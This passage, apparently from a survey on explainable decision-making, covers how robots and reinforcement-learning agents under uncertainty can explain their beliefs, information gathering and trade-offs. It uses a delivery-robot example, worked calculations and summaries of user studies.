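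The explanations had no significant effect on trust, self-reported understanding, correct decisions or mission success when the scout was always right. The paper suggests that people who never had reason to question the scout may not have read its explanations carefully.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers added the three-sensor and confidence messages in a second round of recruitment, after the two-sensor message had failed to help, and shortened the messages by removing advice about the gear, so the groups differ in more than the content of the explanation. Second, all 18 exclusions came from groups that received explanations, which would inflate those groups' success rates if struggling participants gave up. But even if all 18 had been in the three-sensor and confidence groups and had failed every mission, the success rate there would have been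 about 77%, well above the 65.0% without an explanation.

The scores for felt understanding are harder to interpret. People who saw only a confidence figure felt that they understood how the faulty scout made decisions, although the figure shows nothing about the process and they could not have learned from it that the camera was the problem. Wang, Pynadath and Hill call this concerning. Participants also felt that they understood the perfect scout better than the faulty one (5.98 versus 4.70), which suggests that the feeling partly reflects how well things went.

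Outcomes seem to have affected other ratings too. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed data from 199 participants. The sensor readings followed a fixed script, so two people with the same scout could get different results only through their own choices. But participants who chose correctly more often rated the scout as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after the analysis controlled for the type of scout and how often they followed its advice. People's behaviour in the game is therefore better evidence about the explanations than their later ratings of the scout.

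In a follow-up study, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military school worked with scouts that were right about 12 of every 15 buildings. Each student worked with some scouts that gave a confidence figure and some that did not. To test understanding directly, the researchers asked the students which components needed repair.

| Measure | No explanation | Confidence |
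|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty components (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Followed the scout's advice | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

With the confidence figure, the students made better decisions and felt that they understood more, but they were worse at identifying what was broken. Perhaps they had less reason to study the scout's mistakes. A confidence figure works well as an explanation for someone deciding whether to follow the robot, but poorly for the engineer who has to fix it.

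### A probability, its evidence or its history

The delivery robot could report its probability of 0.69, the evidence for it, or the whole series of readings. The probability is the shortest and is enough to justify the detour once the listener knows the weights. It gives the listener no way to correct a mistake, however. Suppose an engineer knows that someone has knocked the sensor and that it is now right only 60% of the time. From the starting probability of 0.2 and the "crowded" reading, the engineer can recalculate:

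p = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

At that probability the corridor costs about 9.5, so the robot should have gone in. Nobody could work this out from the 0.69 alone.

The history can matter even when it doesn't change the belief. Suppose the robot takes three readings, "crowded", "clear" and "crowded", while the corridor stays the same and the sensor's errors are independent. The "clear" reading cancels one of the others, so the belief is again 0.69. The robot should act as it would after a single "crowded" reading, but an engineer might want to know that consecutive readings disagreed twice.

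Evidence also gives a doubtful listener something to check. In experiments reported in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), many participants questioned whether a robot's stated reasons for its actions were true. The paper advises giving such reasons judiciously.

A full list of the agent's beliefs can be less useful than a short selection. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people to rate explanations for a kitchen robot's surprising actions, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. On a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness, explanations giving the few facts that mattered to the action scored 4.38, and those giving a long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. The goal alone scored 1.59 and the action alone 1.53. These are opinions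 about written scenarios, and this kind of robot treats its beliefs as facts without probabilities, but the preference for a selection seems likely to carry over. The delivery robot could report only the beliefs that would have changed its route had they been different. It would include the chance of a crowd in the corridor, because it would have gone in if that chance had been below 30%, and leave out its belief about crowds on another floor.

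### Beliefs too large to report

If a robot is unsure only whether one corridor is crowded or clear, its belief is a single number, the probability that the corridor is crowded. A building with 20 such corridors has more than a million possible combinations, and a full belief gives a probability to each. Robots often can't store such a belief, let alone report it. A common solution is a factored belief, which keeps a separate probability for each variable, in this case 20 numbers.

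A factored belief leaves out how variables depend on each other. Suppose the delivery robot has a second corridor just like the first, and each has a 20% chance of being crowded. The robot reaches the first and sees a crowd. If crowds form independently, the second corridor still costs 8 and the robot should try it. If both corridors fill up whenever a lecture ends, the second is certain to be crowded and costs 24, so the robot should take the detour. A report of "20% for each corridor" describes the robot's initial belief accurately in both cases, but doesn't show why the robot should try the second corridor in one case and take the detour in the other.

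Even a factored belief may contain too much for a person to follow. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, treat the choice of what to report as a planning problem. At each step, their agent can send a person one fact, along with the probability the agent gives it, or send nothing. A fact earns a score according to how much it reduces the person's weighted uncertainty,

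S = −Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the person gives to possibility i and wᵢ is how much the person cares about it.

In their example, an object may be any of four types, which start out equally likely. The person gives the types weights of 10, 5, 1 and 1, which makes the weighted uncertainty about 5.89. The agent first rules out the third type. It doesn't report this, because doing so would lower the uncertainty by only 0.03 and the person has set a minimum reduction of 1. It then rules out the first type and reports that, since this would lower the uncertainty by 3.3. The person now gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the other three types, including the third, which the agent has already ruled out. The agent gives 1/2 to each of the two remaining types. Everything the agent reported is true, but the person is wrong about what it believes, so an action that is sensible given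 the agent's belief may look odd to the person.

How much the agent leaves out also depends on the scoring rule. The agent behaves as described when the score is the logarithm of the gain, which rewards frequent small messages. If the score is instead the square of the gain, the agent in the example stays silent until it has identified the object.

### What the listener already knows

The robot's report of a 69% chance of a crowd explains its detour even if the corridor is empty. A receptionist who can see into the corridor can tell that the belief was wrong, but a visitor at the front door can't. The robot may have no information about which of them is listening or what either has seen.

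A listener can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the receptionist can't see the corridor but has a screen that shows the robot's sensor reading. The receptionist's initial estimate that the corridor is crowded is 0.2, and it rises to 0.69 when the screen shows "crowded". If the robot then reports 69% and the receptionist treats this as separate confirmation, the estimate rises to about 0.95, although there has been only one reading. The robot could prevent this by saying that its estimate comes from that reading.

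To choose an explanation that suits the listener, the robot needs to estimate what the listener knows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) represents this knowledge as the set of states that fit everything the listener has observed. After each action by the robot, the new set contains every state that some action could have led to from a state in the old set, if that transition would have produced what the listener just observed. The robot can compute the same set if it knows what the listener observed.

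Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, tried this in a cooking game where a person and a robot each saw only part of the kitchen. In one scene, the person put down a plate out of the robot's sight. The robot still assumed that the person was holding the plate, and therefore that the person believed this too. The researchers paused the game to ask 30 participants about the kitchen and compared their answers with the robot's predictions. Neither prediction method scored above 50–75%. Restricting the robot's view did not make its predictions significantly worse, and even with a view of the whole kitchen it averaged only 55–75%. The main difficulty was apparently that people miss, misunderstand or forget things in front of them, which a record of what they could see does not capture.

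### Choosing explanations by type of user

Instead of tracking everything a person knows, a robot can try to work out what kind of user it has. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, set this up as a second POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the user's type. The robot shows its plan step by step and can add messages that correct the user's picture of the task. The user marks each step as expected or unexpected. Messages have a cost and so do unexpected steps, and the robot tries to keep the total low. After each round it updates its belief about the type t:

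b′(t) ∝ b(t) · Πᵢ P(lᵢ | τᵢ, E, t)

Here lᵢ is the user's label for step τᵢ, and E is the set of messages so far.

Suppose the delivery robot's listener is equally likely to be a regular, who knows that the corridor fills up between lectures, or a visitor, who doesn't. Without an explanation, a visitor would call the detour unexpected 90% of the time and a regular 10% of the time. If the listener does call it unexpected, the chance that they are a visitor rises from 50% to 90%, and the robot can then explain about the crowd. If the robot had explained straight away, both types would probably have found the detour expected, and it would have learned little about its listener.

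In a user study, 20 people received explanations chosen in this way for a rescue robot's plan, and 20 received explanations meant to satisfy every type of user at once. On average, the personalised group finished in 101 seconds, compared with 120 for the other group, and found 0.65 steps unexplained at the end, compared with 1.45. They also scored 3.45 out of 4 on a quiz about the task, compared with 2.6. The planner assumed that it would know the user's type after the next step, so it assigned no benefit to withholding a message to find out the type. In simulations, it did about as well as a planner that looked further ahead. The advantage therefore came from responding to the users' labels, not from deliberately testing the users.

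The types were unusually clear-cut because the researchers gave each participant one of five prepared sets of mistaken facts about the task. Real users' misunderstandings are probably messier. The method also stops explaining once the user expects the action, whatever the reason. A visitor who wrongly thinks the corridor is closed for cleaning would expect the detour and hear nothing about crowds.

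### Acting so that an observer can understand

An agent can also convey information through its movements. Researchers call behaviour legible if it reveals the agent's goal, explicable if it fits what an observer expects, and predictable if the observer can easily guess what comes next. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) plans such behaviour for an observer who sees the agent only some of the time. The agent simulates the observer, assuming that they expect nearly optimal routes and update a belief by Bayes' rule after each glimpse. To make its behaviour legible, the agent receives a penalty at each step that grows with the distance between the observer's belief and the agent's true goal.

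One simulated maze has three possible goals, and the observer can see only one row of cells. An agent heading for the left goal goes to the leftmost visible cell, then steps out of sight and back several times before moving on, because each appearance there makes the left goal seem more likely. The total penalty for travel and unclear goals in this maze was 3.59, compared with 4.12 for an agent that ignored the observer. The travel part rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. In another maze, where the observer notices the agent in a visible cell only half the time, the agent takes a longer path with more visible cells.

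The delivery robot might similarly pass the reception desk so that the receptionist sees which way it turns. This route would not save time, avoid collisions or give the robot new information, so an explanation would have to mention the receptionist.

Lepers and colleagues tested their method only on simulated observers and assume that the agent sees the full state of the world and knows what the observer has seen. The delivery robot, however, can't see the corridor and may not know whether the receptionist looked up. In the main version of their method, Chitnis and colleagues also assume that the agent knows the person's initial belief and that only its own messages can change it. The second assumption fails for anyone who can look down the corridor. They suggest that the agent could instead ask the person about part of their belief and treat the rest as another hidden part of the world.

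## Telling information gathering from pursuit of the goal

Agents also act to get information. Cognitive scientists call an action epistemic if it is meant to learn something and pragmatic if it is meant to change the world. The distinction goes back to Kirsh and Maglio. *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* recounts their main example, people playing Tetris. Players often rotate a falling block on the screen to find out where it fits, instead of rotating it in their heads. An observer who thought that players rotate blocks only to place them would take many of these moves for mistakes.

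People are good at recognising epistemic actions in each other. For *Learning looks different from doing*, researchers filmed people shaking an opaque box to learn something, such as how many objects were inside, or to do something, such as shuffle the contents. In four experiments, other people could tell from the shaking who was trying to learn. Croom, Zhou and Firestone found in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions* that observers can even tell what a person is trying to learn.

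When a delivery robot stops in a hallway to run a scanner, observers have no movement to interpret, and the robot looks stuck or overly cautious. The explanation "it is delivering a package" makes the stop more puzzling, since stopping delays the delivery. A useful explanation would include what the robot could learn from the scan and which of its next steps depended on the result.

### When a scan is worth a minute

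Suppose Robot A (p = 0.2, w = 80) and Robot B (p = 0.8, w = 20) both prefer the detour (10) to the corridor (12). Before choosing, each can spend a minute on a scan that is right 90% of the time.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "crowded" reading | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Best route and cost after it | Detour, 10 | Detour, 10 |
| Chance of a "clear" reading | 0.74 | 0.26 |
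| Belief after it | 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31 |
| Best route and cost after it | Corridor, 5.08 | Corridor, 7.08 |
| Expected cost with the scan | 1 + 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 5.08 = 7.36 | 1 + 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 7.08 = 10.24 |

A scans because 7.36 is less than 10, while B takes the detour at once. Only a "clear" reading would change either robot's route, and A is much more likely to get one. But on about one trip in four, A gets a "crowded" reading and takes the detour, arriving a minute later than if it had not scanned. Someone watching that trip would see a wasted minute, even though scanning was a sound decision.

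The most time a robot should spend on information about the corridor is the value of perfect information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, traces the idea to Howard, who in 1966 defined it as what a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant remove the uncertainty. If A knew the truth, it would take the detour 20% of the time and the corridor otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 minutes. Perfect information is therefore worth 4.8 minutes to A. For B, the average would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 minutes, so perfect information is worth only 1.2 minutes.

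The imperfect scan is worth 3.64 minutes to A and 0.76 to B before subtracting the minute it takes. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves that the value before this subtraction can never be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) also subtracts the time the action takes. It defines the value of information as the expected reward of the information-gathering action minus that of the best alternative, which gives 2.64 for A and −0.24 for B. An explanation that includes a value of information should state which definition it uses.

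Whether a robot should scan depends on whether a reading could change its route and how much the change would save, so "It scanned because it was unsure" is not enough of an explanation either. If only one scan is available, A should use it when p is between about 0.05 and 0.50, and B when p is between about 0.38 and 0.76. At p = 0.3 the two robots are equally unsure, but A scans while B goes straight down the corridor. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) uses this variation in the value of observations to save computation, with a planner that considers them only where they are worth it.

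It is sometimes worthwhile for an agent to gather information several times before acting. In a well-known example that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent receives 10 points for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 each time it listens. Listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure, but opening the right-hand door would still yield −6.5 points on average. The best long-run plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five. An observer who thinks the first sound is enough to locate the tiger would find the rest of the listening pointless.

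A planner can miss the value of repeated scans. At p = 0.6, a single scan gives Robot A an expected cost of 10.88, worse than the detour. If A can scan again after a "clear" reading, the expected cost falls to 9.68, so it should start scanning. A planner that simulates possible futures has to try this sequence often enough to discover the benefit. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* points out that such planners usually spend less of their simulation time on information gathering, because it delays rewards. An agent that does not scan may therefore have had too little time to plan.

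Other planners simplify the problem by assuming that the agent will see the full state after its next action. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* shows that these planners can't choose informative actions properly. For Robot A, such a planner would assign the same cost, 1 + 5.2 = 6.2, to a one-minute scan and to standing still with the scanner off. If A then stops for a minute, the explanation "it is gathering information" would be false.

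### Giving the agent the missing facts

One way to find out whether missing information explains an action is to supply the information and see what changes. Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, turn this into a method called Sequential Information Probing. Their opening example is a self-driving car at a junction. The car's estimate of the traffic improves while it waits and gets worse while it moves. The efficient route goes straight ahead, but the car might lose track of the traffic halfway across, so it waits and then turns right onto a longer route.

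If someone reveals the traffic for one step, the car waits less but still turns right. If they reveal it for several steps, the car sometimes goes straight. A single revealed observation would therefore not show that missing information affects the choice of route, which is why the method has to cover a sequence of steps. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set F of hidden features, such as the traffic in one lane.
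2. Copy the agent's POMDP, changing only one thing: in the copy, the agent sees the features in F perfectly.
3. Let the agent act in the copy for K steps, then return it to the original world, where F is hidden again.
4. Compare the results with those of an agent that stayed in the original world throughout.
5. Repeat this for every set of features, and divide the total effect among the individual features.

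The method makes two comparisons in step 4. The first, Value of Information, is the gain in expected reward:

VoI(b, F, K) = E[V_F(b, K) − V(b)]

Here V(b) is the value of acting from belief b in the original world, and V_F(b, K) is the value when the agent sees F for K steps. The true state is unknown to anyone running the method, so the method averages over the states the agent considers possible. For the delivery robots with no scanner, revealing the crowd for one step gives 4.8 for A and 1.2 for B, which are the values of perfect information.

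The second comparison, Influence of Information, concerns a particular piece of behaviour. It adds up, over the steps of the behaviour, how much less likely each action becomes when the agent can see F:

IoI = E[Σₜ log₂ π(aₜ | bₜ) − Σₜ log₂ π_F(aₜ | bₜ, F)]

The first term uses the original policy π, and the second uses π_F, the policy for the copied world. A positive result, measured in bits, means that the agent would have been less likely to behave this way had it known. Suppose that a robot takes the best of its three actions (scan, corridor, detour) 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A robot that can see the corridor doesn't need to scan, so the probability that A scans drops from 0.9 to 0.05, and the influence is log₂(0.9/0.05) ≈ 4.2 bits. B's detour becomes less likely only if the corridor is clear, which B considers 20% likely, so the influence is 0.2 × 4.2 ≈ 0.8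 bits.

Step 5 uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It adds the features in every possible order and credits each one with its average contribution. Suppose Robot A has a second corridor just like the first, with an independent 20% chance of a crowd. Seeing either corridor alone saves 4.8 minutes, but seeing both saves only 5.76, because one clear corridor is usually enough. Whichever corridor is revealed first contributes 4.8 minutes and the other contributes 0.96, so each gets the average, 2.88.

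### Three variants and their tests

Mahmud and colleagues propose three ways of returning the agent to the original world. In the first, the agent gets exactly K steps of sight and plans accordingly. In the second, it loses sight with a fixed probability at each step, so it can plan for the extra information but can't rely on it. In the third, which they call myopic, the agent keeps its original policy and acts on the better belief. The myopic variant's Value of Information can't exceed that of the first.

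Some alternatives appear only with the guaranteed variant. For example, the car at the junction won't drive straight across unless it is certain to see the traffic for at least two steps, so the second variant never produced this behaviour, even when the car could see the traffic for more than six steps on average.

The researchers tested the variants on four small driving models: an unprotected left turn (12 states), a crossroads (12), a traffic light (24), and a pedestrian near a junction (36). They ranked the features by their Value of Information at the start of a piece of behaviour and by the size of their influence over the whole of it. The table gives the correlations between the two rankings.

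| Variant | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed K steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Random number of steps | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Myopic | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The features that would help the agent most to know are therefore often the ones that influence its behaviour, though much less reliably at the crossroads and with the pedestrian. This makes Value of Information useful for predicting which features will influence behaviour. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence that either captures the agent's reasons, since both come from the same models.

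The choice of variant can also change the explanation. The correlation between the guaranteed and myopic variants' rankings of features by Value of Information was only 0.19 in the pedestrian model, compared with 0.82 on the left turn.

The guaranteed variant took the most computation to prepare, and its computing time grew faster than linearly with K. Most of this computation happens before the agent is in use. For agents with too many states to list, Mahmud and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values for every feature set. With no features revealed, the network's choices matched the original agent's 91% to 99% of the time, but its explanations varied more from one training run to the next.

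They also installed the method in a real self-driving car, which used about 20 POMDPs for different kinds of encounter and produced 10 explanations a second for each. The developers' screen showed a question mark over each feature, which was brighter when the feature's Value of Information was higher. On a city test drive, the car stopped at a red light, and no question mark appeared because the car had no uncertainty about the light's colour. When the light turned green, the car stayed still and a question mark lit up over the traffic light. Fainter ones appeared on an oncoming vehicle, which would matter once the car had passed the light.

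A passenger might have thought the car was overcautious or unresponsive. The display suggests, but doesn't prove, that the car was waiting to confirm that the light had changed. A slow motor would have produced the same pause with the same question mark displayed, and the researchers don't report the light's influence on this particular wait. They also ran no user study, so there is no evidence yet that the question marks help developers or passengers understand the car.

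### Caution, cheap looks and double purposes

Mahmud and colleagues use Influence of Information to tell information-seeking from goal-directed behaviour, reasoning that an agent has less reason to seek information it already has. But a lack of information also makes agents cautious. B's detour has an influence of 0.8 bits, although B learns nothing from it. The measure shows that an action depends on missing information, but not that the agent acted to get that information.

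A better test for that purpose leaves the agent ignorant but makes the action uninformative. If A knew that its scanner would give random readings, the scan would take a minute and change nothing, so A would skip it, but B would still take the detour. Wei's definition of the value of information in a POMDP uses a similar comparison, between an agent that plans to use future observations and one that plans as if it will never receive any.

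Value of Information can mislead in the opposite direction when looking takes little time, because it measures what the agent would gain beyond what it can already find out for itself. Once A has its scanner, its expected time is 7.36 minutes, and revealing the crowd saves only 2.16 minutes instead of 4.8. With a perfect scan that took six seconds, the saving would be 0.1 minutes, so a question mark over the corridor would be almost invisible just as A was about to look.

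Telling the two apart is even harder when one action serves both purposes. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves forward, crashes, and learns from the crash that it is in a dead end. Suppose that Robot A has no scanner but can see for certain whether there is a crowd by walking to the corridor entrance, which takes one of the corridor's four minutes. If there is a crowd, it walks back for a minute and takes the detour. The table shows the expected cost of this walk and of three variations on it.

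| How A spends the first minute | It learns nothing | It learns whether there is a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Standing at the start | 11 | 6.2 |
| Walking to the entrance | 12 | 5.6 |

Information saves 4.8 minutes if A stands still and 6.4 if it walks. Walking adds a minute if A learns nothing and saves 0.6 if it learns about the crowd. There is no single answer to how much of the walk was for information and how much was for progress, because the value of each depends on the other. A Shapley split would attribute a saving of 5.6 minutes to the information and an added 0.2 minutes to the walking, but the robot's program computes only one expected cost for the walk. A faithful explanation could be "I went to the entrance because I could see from there whether to go on, and if the corridor was clear I would already be on my way."

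All these figures also depend on the agent's model. If the corridor is crowded only one day in five, B's belief of 0.8 is wrong, and knowing the truth each day would save it an average of 4.8 minutes a trip, not 1.2. The 90% scan would lower B's actual average to 6.76 minutes, but B never scans because its mistaken belief makes the scan seem not worthwhile. A report that B valued perfect information at 1.2 minutes would be faithful to B's reasoning, but an engineer who took that figure as a fact about the building would leave the mistaken belief uncorrected.

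The method takes much more computation as features are added, because each one doubles the number of sets to examine. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets. The car avoided this by using separate small models, but the method then can't measure the combined value of two facts that belong to different models.

### Agents that score information separately

Some agents do have a separate term for information. In active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Its most common form, as Wei gives it, is

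G = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))]

The first part is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects observations o that it prefers under P̃. The second is the epistemic value, the average distance between the agent's beliefs about the state s before and after an observation. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies this to driving near hidden pedestrians, where the epistemic value rewards a car for edging out to see past an obstruction.

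An explanation of such an agent's decision can include the two terms that the program actually added. But epistemic value measures how much the agent learns, not how useful the knowledge is. The scan gives Robots A and B the same expected information, about 0.36 bits, because beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally uncertain. But it is worth 3.64 minutes to A and 0.76 minutes to B.

The standard version also scores fixed sequences of actions, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, so it doesn't account for how a later action could depend on what the agent sees. Leaving aside what the robots might learn on the routes themselves, both would compare "scan, then detour" at 11 minutes with "detour" at 10. If one bit of information counted for more than about 2.8 minutes, both would scan, even though the information isn't worth the time for B. Otherwise, neither would scan.

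Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, the epistemic term partly makes up for planning with fixed action sequences by lowering the upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. One assumption is that the rewards are large enough to keep information from distracting the agent from its task. An ordinary reward-maximising agent doesn't need this term because it already values information for improving its later decisions. It would therefore be wrong to explain that agent's behaviour by saying "it scanned partly out of curiosity".

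Even active inference allows more than one way to make the split. Wei also divides the same total into risk (how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how noisy the observations are likely to be). *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines agents in a world that changes linearly and has Gaussian sensor noise of constant size. There the epistemic term is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect the choice, however large it is. Explaining a choice therefore requires comparing the terms across the available actions.

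The separation is cleaner in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good parameter values when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The optimiser picks the configuration with the lowest score m − λ·se, where m is the predicted result (lower is better), se is the prediction's uncertainty and λ sets how strongly the optimiser favours exploration. *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) splits each parameter's contribution to this score into a part from m and a part from λ·se. A user can then see whether the optimiser proposed an odd value because the predicted result was good or because the prediction was uncertain.

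They tested this on the problem of adjusting a wearable suit that supports the back during lifting, using preference data from 15 people. A simulated user overruled the optimiser when the part of its proposal based on predicted results conflicted with the user's own knowledge. These teams of simulated user and optimiser found better settings than four alternatives, including the optimiser alone, for all 15 people, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10. But the simulated user was a second optimiser that began with 90 data points, while the first began with three. When the researchers drastically reduced the second optimiser's initial data, every team did worse than the optimiser alone. The experiment shows that the split contains useful information, but no human had to understand it.

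For agents that act over many steps, *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) estimates how much a piece of information improved a later decision and credits the earlier action that obtained it. In the delivery example, a "clear" reading moves Robot A from the detour, at 10 minutes, to the corridor, at 5.08, so the scan receives a credit of 4.92 minutes. A "crowded" reading leaves A on the detour, so the scan receives no credit. The average over both readings is 0.74 × 4.92 ≈ 3.64 minutes, which is the scan's value before subtracting the resources scanning uses. An explanation based on the credit from a single trip would therefore make the scan look useless whenever it found a crowd, although A had the same good reason to scan every time.

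## Explaining trade-offs between objectives

After the delivery robot has updated its belief, it still has to weigh delivery time against collisions. Researchers began designing programs to explain such trade-offs in the 1980s, for computers that advised people. *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) describes a computer operator whose system will crash unless a huge file leaves the print queue. Deleting the file would anger its owner, printing it on expensive paper would waste money, and copying it to tape would take up the operator's time. Klein proposed a program that would justify a choice from a weighted sum of such factors and let people change the sum if the justification did not convince them. *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988) presented a program for physicians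 that justified the better option in English, without formulas, probabilities or utility values. *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (Klein and Shortliffe, 1994) continued this work. Klein's book *Decision-Analytic Intelligent Systems* covers choices whose outcomes are certain. A robot's outcomes are uncertain and depend on many later actions, so a program that explains its trade-offs first has to estimate how each action will affect each objective.

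### One value for each objective

A reinforcement learning agent often chooses the action with the highest Q-value, which is the total reward it expects if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. Since a combined score explains little, reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each type of reward c, and these add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why an agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, take the difference for each type:

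Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A bar chart of these differences shows where a₁ is better and where it is worse. The same subtraction works for the delivery robot, with its belief in place of the state. At p = 0.69 and w = 40, the detour is better by 13.8 minutes of delay on collisions and worse by 6 minutes on travel time, so it is better by 7.8 minutes overall.

Two bars are easy to read, but some agents would need many more. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had over ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose the delivery robot had four more objectives, with weights that convert each one into minutes.

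| Objective | Detour's advantage over the corridor |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | +13.8 |
| Staying out of people's way | +4 |
| Sparing the wheels | +1 |
| Not disturbing offices | −9 |
| Travel time | −6 |
| Battery use | −1 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages, which gives d = 9 + 6 + 1 = 16.
2. Add advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed d. Collisions alone give 13.8, which is too little, but collisions and staying out of people's way give 17.8.
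3. Show that every advantage in this set is necessary. Without the smaller one, the set would be worth v = 13.8. The smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds v consists of disturbing offices and travel time, which total 15.

The robot could then say, "I took the detour to avoid collisions and stay out of people's way, although it disturbs the offices and takes longer." This explanation leaves out the wheels and the battery, but a listener can still check that the choice follows from the robot's numbers. If one action is better on every objective, both sets are empty. If the only objectives are minutes and collisions, the explanation has to include both, so the method doesn't shorten it.

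Each bar combines the amount of something the agent expects with the weight the agent gives it. Robots A and B would therefore produce identical charts for the detour, +8 for collisions and −6 for time, even though their beliefs and weights differ. The charts would differ if they also showed the number of collisions each robot expects in the corridor, 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B.

### Bars that match the choice but not the future

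A learning agent has to estimate its Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves Q_c towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods, which make different assumptions about that next action:

- Decomposed Q-learning assumes the action with the highest total value.
- Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, assumes for each type of reward the action that is best for that type alone.
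- Decomposed SARSA assumes the action the agent actually takes during training, which is sometimes random because the agent is exploring.

Suppose the delivery robot learns by HRA and is approaching the junction where its two routes divide. HRA computes the robot's value for time as if it will take the corridor, which takes 4 minutes, and its value for collisions as if it will take the detour, which has no collisions. Together, the two values describe a 4-minute trip without collisions, which neither route can provide if there may be a crowd.

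Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the consequences in a small grid world with a treasure worth 15 points and gold bars worth 10. When the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure, it drove into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game at once. The agent calculated its value for gold as if it would collect the gold later, and its value for treasure as if it would still collect the treasure, so driving into the wall seemed to keep both available. A chart of these values accurately shows the numbers that the program compared, but it misrepresents what the agent will do next. Decomposed Q-learning avoids this problem, and the paper proves that its separate values converge to the correct ones for the best policy when the agent stores them in a table.

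The charts can also reveal problems that don't show in the total. In Lunar Lander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing, designers guide learning with small "shaping" rewards for things like slowing down. Two of the agents learned to land safely every time, but close to the ground, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most, their minimal explanations for firing the main engine listed speed and distance from the landing pad. The rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly affected their decisions. In the HRA agent, the researchers found large positive values for penalties that can only be negative, and traced the error to the algorithm that trained the network.

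### What the charts help people judge

These discoveries came from experts, whereas *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Its reward bars showed six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. At each decision point, participants predicted the attack, then saw it along with any explanation their group received. One group got reward bars, another saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values), a third both and a fourth neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

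People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, gave better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its total score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent had also seen them. The flaw was that the agent predicted large penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned by SARSA, so its value estimates still accounted for the random attacks it made during training, although it no longer made any. A chart that exposes an error like this is useful to someone looking for faults, but very few people noticed this one.

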